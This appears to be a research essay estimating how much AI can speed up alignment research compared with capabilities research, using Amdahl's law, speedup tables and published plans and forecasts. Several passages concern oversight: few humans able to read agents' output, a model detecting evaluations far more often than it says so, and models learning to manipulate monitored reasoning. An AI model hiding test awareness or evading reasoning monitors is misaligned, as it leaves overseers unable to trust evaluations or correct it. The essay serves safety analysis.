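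The same tools would help less in a field that needs more judgement. Suppose, for example, that human steps originally took 5% of the time in Anthropic's capabilities research and that people still do them at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to make everything else 5.2 times faster for a labour speedup of 4.3x, and 19 times faster for 10x. In the deception study, where human steps took 35% of the time, the same assistance would produce speedups of only 2.1x and 2.6x. If the elasticity of substitution between judgement and the rest of the work were 0.5, the speedups in that study would be 2.4x and 3.5x.

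The difference in progress would be smaller than the difference in labour speedups, because alignment research usually depends less on compute. Under Cotra's square-root rule, labour speedups of 4.3x and 10x make algorithms improve about 2.1 and 3.2 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. If the labour exponent for alignment were 0.9, speedups of 2.1x and 2.6x would make alignment research progress about 2.0 and 2.4 times as fast. On these numbers, alignment research would almost keep pace with algorithms research in the first case and fall behind in the second. As AI gets faster, the human steps limit alignment research more, and its lower need for compute no longer makes up for the delay.

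A direct comparison between safety teams and other teams would be better evidence than this arithmetic, but none of the company figures above separates them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The division matters because agents also need computing power, so a safety team with a small allocation could run fewer of them even if its work suited them equally well.

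Among the groups in METR's survey, METR's own staff, who mostly evaluate AI systems, were the closest to safety researchers. They reported the smallest gains in value of any group METR examined. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff gave more realistic answers because they know that developers overestimated their speedups in the 2025 trial, but says they may instead have corrected too far. It adds that their tasks may differ from other people's, or that they may be less able to move their time to work where AI helps most. Only these last two explanations would mean that evaluation research itself gains less from AI.

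METR recommends that AI companies survey more people, ask about the value of the work instead of its speed, and put the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people judging their own output. If Anthropic or OpenAI asked separately about its alignment and capabilities teams, it could compare the answers to see whether alignment research is falling behind, even if everyone overstated the gains equally.

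## What plans for automated alignment research assume, compared with the ceilings

Few plans for automated alignment research specify how much faster the research has to go. The tenfold figure usually comes from guesses about how much work remains and how little time there will be to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, notes that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If people without AI would need five to ten years for that work, it has to go ten times faster.

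### The plans and the speeds they imply

In mid-2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. This AI would choose problems and interpret results itself, so the plan also automated the steps that people do when they direct AI assistance. The speed the plan required has to be inferred. If building the AI researcher had taken two years, and the remaining work would have taken people another 20, the AI would have had two years to do that work and would have needed to go ten times as fast as people.

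OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share, so the team's work did not test how fast such a plan could go.

Lukas Finnveden estimated numbers in the same year. He considered a cautious developer, some months ahead of its competitors, that stops improving its AI when further progress becomes too dangerous and puts all its systems to work on alignment. He assumed that 100 tokens (word fragments) of model output, produced in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each, achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's time. At 50 tokens a second per stream, an AI researcher works five times as fast as a person. It also runs around the clock instead of eight hours a day, so it does 15 months of work in a month. The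 chips that trained the model could run about 15,000 such researchers, and each could do seven and a half years of work during a six-month lead.

He admitted that he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. The 15x is also how much faster the AI researchers would think, not how much faster research would progress. He warned that human supervisors could hold back the whole effort because they are slow and few. On his numbers, the AI researchers would do 225,000 months of work every month, so even 1,000 full-time supervisors would have only about 43 minutes to check each month of work.

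Carlsmith gives no speedup figure for his alignment MVP. He expects it to work at least as well as human labour and "much faster", and he lists running out of time as a way to fail even once it is built. He would automate empirical research early and use large amounts of it to test and improve the methods for checking everything else. People might still supervise at that stage, but AI would do all the cognitive tasks.

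OpenAI's present plan resembles its old one, with more emphasis on human involvement. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes that OpenAI intends to build an automated AI researcher, iterate with it on the alignment problem and find ways for people to remain part of the process. He does not say how much this would speed up research. In April, Anthropic asked whether its models could help alignment researchers as much as they help develop their successors, without setting a target.

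Kokotajlo and Lifland give multipliers, but for research on more capable AI. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it, with little growth in compute in either case. Their figures are 5x for the superhuman coder, 25x for the superhuman AI researcher, 250x for a "superintelligent AI researcher" far better than any person, and 2,000x for superintelligence in every field. People direct the research only at the 5x stage. The 25x figure is based mostly on AI researchers' answers to questions about hypothetical scenarios, and according to a disclaimer from December 2025, the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. In the scenario, as quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, 400,000 copies of one system are working together "as a near-perfect hive mind" by November 2027.

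| Plan or forecast | Speedup | Where the figure comes from | Do people keep the human steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment (2023) | 10x, if 20 years of work had to fit into two | Inferred, with invented amounts of work | No |
| Finnveden (2023) | 15x speed of thought, with 15,000 copies | His own | No, though people might supervise |
| Carlsmith's alignment MVP | "Much faster" | His own words, without a number | No, though people might supervise |
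| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | 5x | The forecast's own, for AI research generally | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, later stages | 25x, 250x and 2,000x | The forecast's own, for AI research generally | No |
| A critical period of 6 to 12 months | 10x, if it has to hold 5 to 10 years of work | Inferred | Not specified |
| OpenAI (2026) | None | Not applicable | In part: AI would set research questions, and people would stay involved |

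### How the *AI 2027* forecast has fared

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) pushed the group's forecast for the full automation of coding back by about three to five years. A significant reason was that the group now expected smaller speedups before that point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, using data up to July.

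Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they inferred from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman roughly when a company would choose to have them and no human researchers over having the world's best human researchers and no AI.

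Lifland and colleagues get different dates from different methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if it has to match a speedup of 1.7x in November, and a later date if it also has to match 1.2x in May. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

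The *AI 2027* multipliers count only algorithmic progress, whereas the 1.7x is for overall progress, so the two are not directly comparable. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, 1.7x overall corresponds to about 2x on the *AI 2027* scale, well below the scenario's 5x for human-directed research with superhuman coders.

### What a short window can hold

Multiplying a window's length by the speedup gives the amount of research it can hold, measured in years at the old rate.

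| Speedup | Progress in 6 months | Progress in 12 months | Time needed for five years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 43 months |
| 2.6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 23 months |
| 5x | 2.5 years | 5 years | 12 months |
| 10x | 5 years | 10 years | 6 months |

The 2.6x row is the speedup Amdahl's law gives for the deception study if AI does everything except the human steps 20 times faster. At that rate, five years of such research would take about 23 months, so a company that had six months would finish 17 months late.

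The table assumes a constant speed, but some waits stay the same length however fast the researchers and agents work. If each experiment needs three weeks of machine time and depends on the previous one's result, at most eight fit in six months.

Forecasters also disagree about how long the window will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

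In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have changed their forecasts too quickly. He argues that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which is not evidence about how soon that research will lead to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. People who expect a long delay before such AI usually think it requires data from fields outside AI research, which faster AI research does not supply. Tadepalli also thinks growth in computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity.

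The disagreement matters more for human-directed research than for the faster plans. Research at 2.6x speed would make almost eight years of progress in a three-year window, enough for a programme that needs five, but only about 1.3 years of progress in a six-month window.

### The race with capabilities research

Capabilities research partly determines how long the window lasts, so the relative speed of alignment research also matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people without AI would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, if the coder wasn't one already. If AI made this work a steady 5 times faster, it would take less than ten months. Alignment research going 2.6 times faster over the same period would make 2.1 years of progress. That is about half of what it would have completed before the milestone without any AI assistance.

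If both kinds of research went five times faster, alignment would again get its four years of progress, only sooner. A company could also get those four years of alignment progress by slowing its capabilities research to a 2.6x speedup.

Later in the scenario, even a tenfold speedup of alignment research is too slow to keep up with capabilities. In the version where developers race, AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence between March and December 2027. In those nine months, capabilities advance by as much as they would in about 118 years without AI assistance, based on the sum of the median estimates for each stage. Alignment research would make two years of progress in the same period at 2.6x and seven and a half at 10x. The 118-year figure is very rough, since the forecast's 80% range is 2.4 to 1,000,000 years for the last stage and 2.3 to 380 years for the one before it. No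 one knows how many years of alignment research a given gain in capabilities requires, either.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) expects alignment to lag, mainly because capabilities research has better metrics. When SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, came out in 2024, the strongest public model solved about 20% of it. By early 2026, several models solved more than 85%. Alignment tests are easier to game because models can notice them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of that awareness in 29%. Pachocki, who works at an AI company, confirms part of the argument, saying that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than other skills.

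Lermen also estimates how much of the agents' work people could read. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, they write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one part in 10,000 of that output. Even if reading one part in 1,000 were enough, it would take 10,000 people. Capabilities teams can leave most of the output unread as long as scores keep rising, but alignment teams that do so may miss the one record that matters.

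There are also reasons to expect alignment research to keep up. It usually needs less computing power. Carlsmith also points out that companies will meet the same evaluation problems when they try to automate other valuable work, so they will work hard to solve them. But he cautions that the solutions may arrive too late, and that a mistake in another field may do far less harm than one in alignment.

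Pachocki gives a different reason, which is that past advances in alignment grew out of general AI progress. His examples are training from human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible with reasoning models. If the pattern holds, faster capabilities research also speeds up alignment. But he reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on this monitoring, as models get better at manipulating their written reasoning and at completing tasks without it. He concedes that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

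The case for a lag seems stronger where the work needs new judgements, since nothing described in the counterarguments would speed up those judgements. Companies can still change the ratio by slowing capabilities work. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic" acceleration in capabilities as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company wrote in a filing that it may imminently meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A similar measure for alignment research would show whether the gap is growing.

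### Which parameter matters most

The table applies the speedup formula to three human shares. All its inputs are illustrative. A share of 10% might describe work with a ready-made score, 35% corresponds to the deception study, and 70% might describe theoretical work. Each row after the first changes one thing.

| Assumptions | Human share 10% | Human share 35% | Human share 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
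| Everything except the human steps goes 20x faster (a = 20) | 6.9x | 2.6x | 1.4x |
| It goes 40x faster instead | 8.2x | 2.7x | 1.4x |
| The human steps also go 3x faster | 12.8x | 6.7x | 4.0x |
| Review adds 5% of the project's original time | 5.1x | 2.3x | 1.3x |
| σ is 0.5 instead of zero | 11.0x | 4.1x | 1.7x |
| σ is 1 instead of zero | 14.8x | 7.0x | 2.5x |

For work with a ready-made score, review overhead deserves the most attention, because adding 5% to it reduces the overall speedup by more than doubling the agents' speed would increase it. Some of this human work must also be repeated with every new model, because benchmarks need fresh curation once their tasks become easy for more capable models, as Chen and colleagues note.

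For ordinary experiments, the speedup depends far more on σ and the speed of the human steps than on the speed of the agents. Tripling the speed of human judgement is a generous assumption, since Africa guessed a twofold improvement for formalisation alone. If all the human steps went twice as fast, the three results would be 10.5x, 4.8x and 2.7x. If 5% review grows with the number of experiments, the deception study's speedup at a σ of 0.5 falls from 4.1x to 3.0x.

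Only faster human thinking makes much difference to theoretical work. A high σ would help a little, but is least plausible here because theorists have few experiments to substitute for thought.

A tenfold speedup is hard to reach once review takes any time. If review adds 5% of the original time and agents work 20 times faster, people would also have to do the human steps 20 times faster, whatever share of the work those steps make up. A tenfold speedup leaves a tenth of the original time, and review uses half of that, so all the other work has to fit into the remaining twentieth.

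These are also labour speedups. With a labour exponent of 0.9, tenfold progress requires a labour speedup of about 13x, and only the 14.8x figure in the table clearly exceeds that.

### Institutions as the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* objects to the plans on different grounds. It disputes their central assumption that AI capability limits alignment research, and that the research will therefore speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. The paper argues that structural barriers hold automated alignment research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It therefore rejects the forecast of a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

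The history of Superalignment fits this argument, because a smarter model would not have given the team the computing power that OpenAI had promised. Institutional delays also matter more as research gets faster. Suppose a project takes a year, including two weeks of waiting for approval. If AI makes the other 50 weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes seven weeks, a speedup of 7.4x instead of 10x.

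Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but the best available answer is in Pachocki's essay. He says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise from their training, and that they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, intelligence does limit an important part of the field, and reorganising the research would not remove that limit. The August study adds some practical support, since a small team got useful methods for ten known failures by giving agents good benchmarks and chips.

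This reply shows that more capable AI can help, but not that alignment research as a whole would speed up proportionally. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automation accelerates progress towards aligned AI. A company still has to fund the work, provide chips for it and act on the results. If those arrangements take years to set up, they have to be in place before a window of 6 to 12 months begins.

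### Which plans can keep people in charge

If agents work 20 times faster and there is no review or substitution, a fivefold speedup requires a human share of at most about 16%, and a tenfold speedup requires at most about 5%. Programmes to fix known failures that already have good tests might meet the fivefold condition, because people make most of their judgements before the search begins. At that speed, such a programme could make two and a half to five years of progress in a 6-to-12-month window with people still in charge.

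Ordinary alignment experiments could match the 5x speedup that *AI 2027* assigns to human-directed capabilities research only if running more experiments could replace much of the human thought involved. With a human share of 35%, σ would have to be about 0.7, even without review. Theoretical work would fall far short of 5x under any assumption in the table.

The faster plans require delegating judgement. Superalignment, Finnveden's calculation, Carlsmith's alignment MVP and the *AI 2027* stages from 25x upwards all have AI doing the work of a whole researcher. Whether OpenAI's current plan does too depends on what "part of the loop" comes to mean. If the researcher in the deception study kept only her ten hours of evaluation, the speedup would be 6.9x, or 5.1x with review. A year of this research would produce five to seven years of progress, but ten hours might no longer be enough for evaluation,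 because she would be judging conclusions whose question and interpretation came from the AI.

A company that wants to keep all the human steps can instead try to get more time for the research. Lifland and colleagues, who think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Pachocki expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until developers share common safety standards. At a 2.6x speedup, five years of alignment research would take almost two years and ten would take nearly four, so a slowdown of a few months would not be enough.
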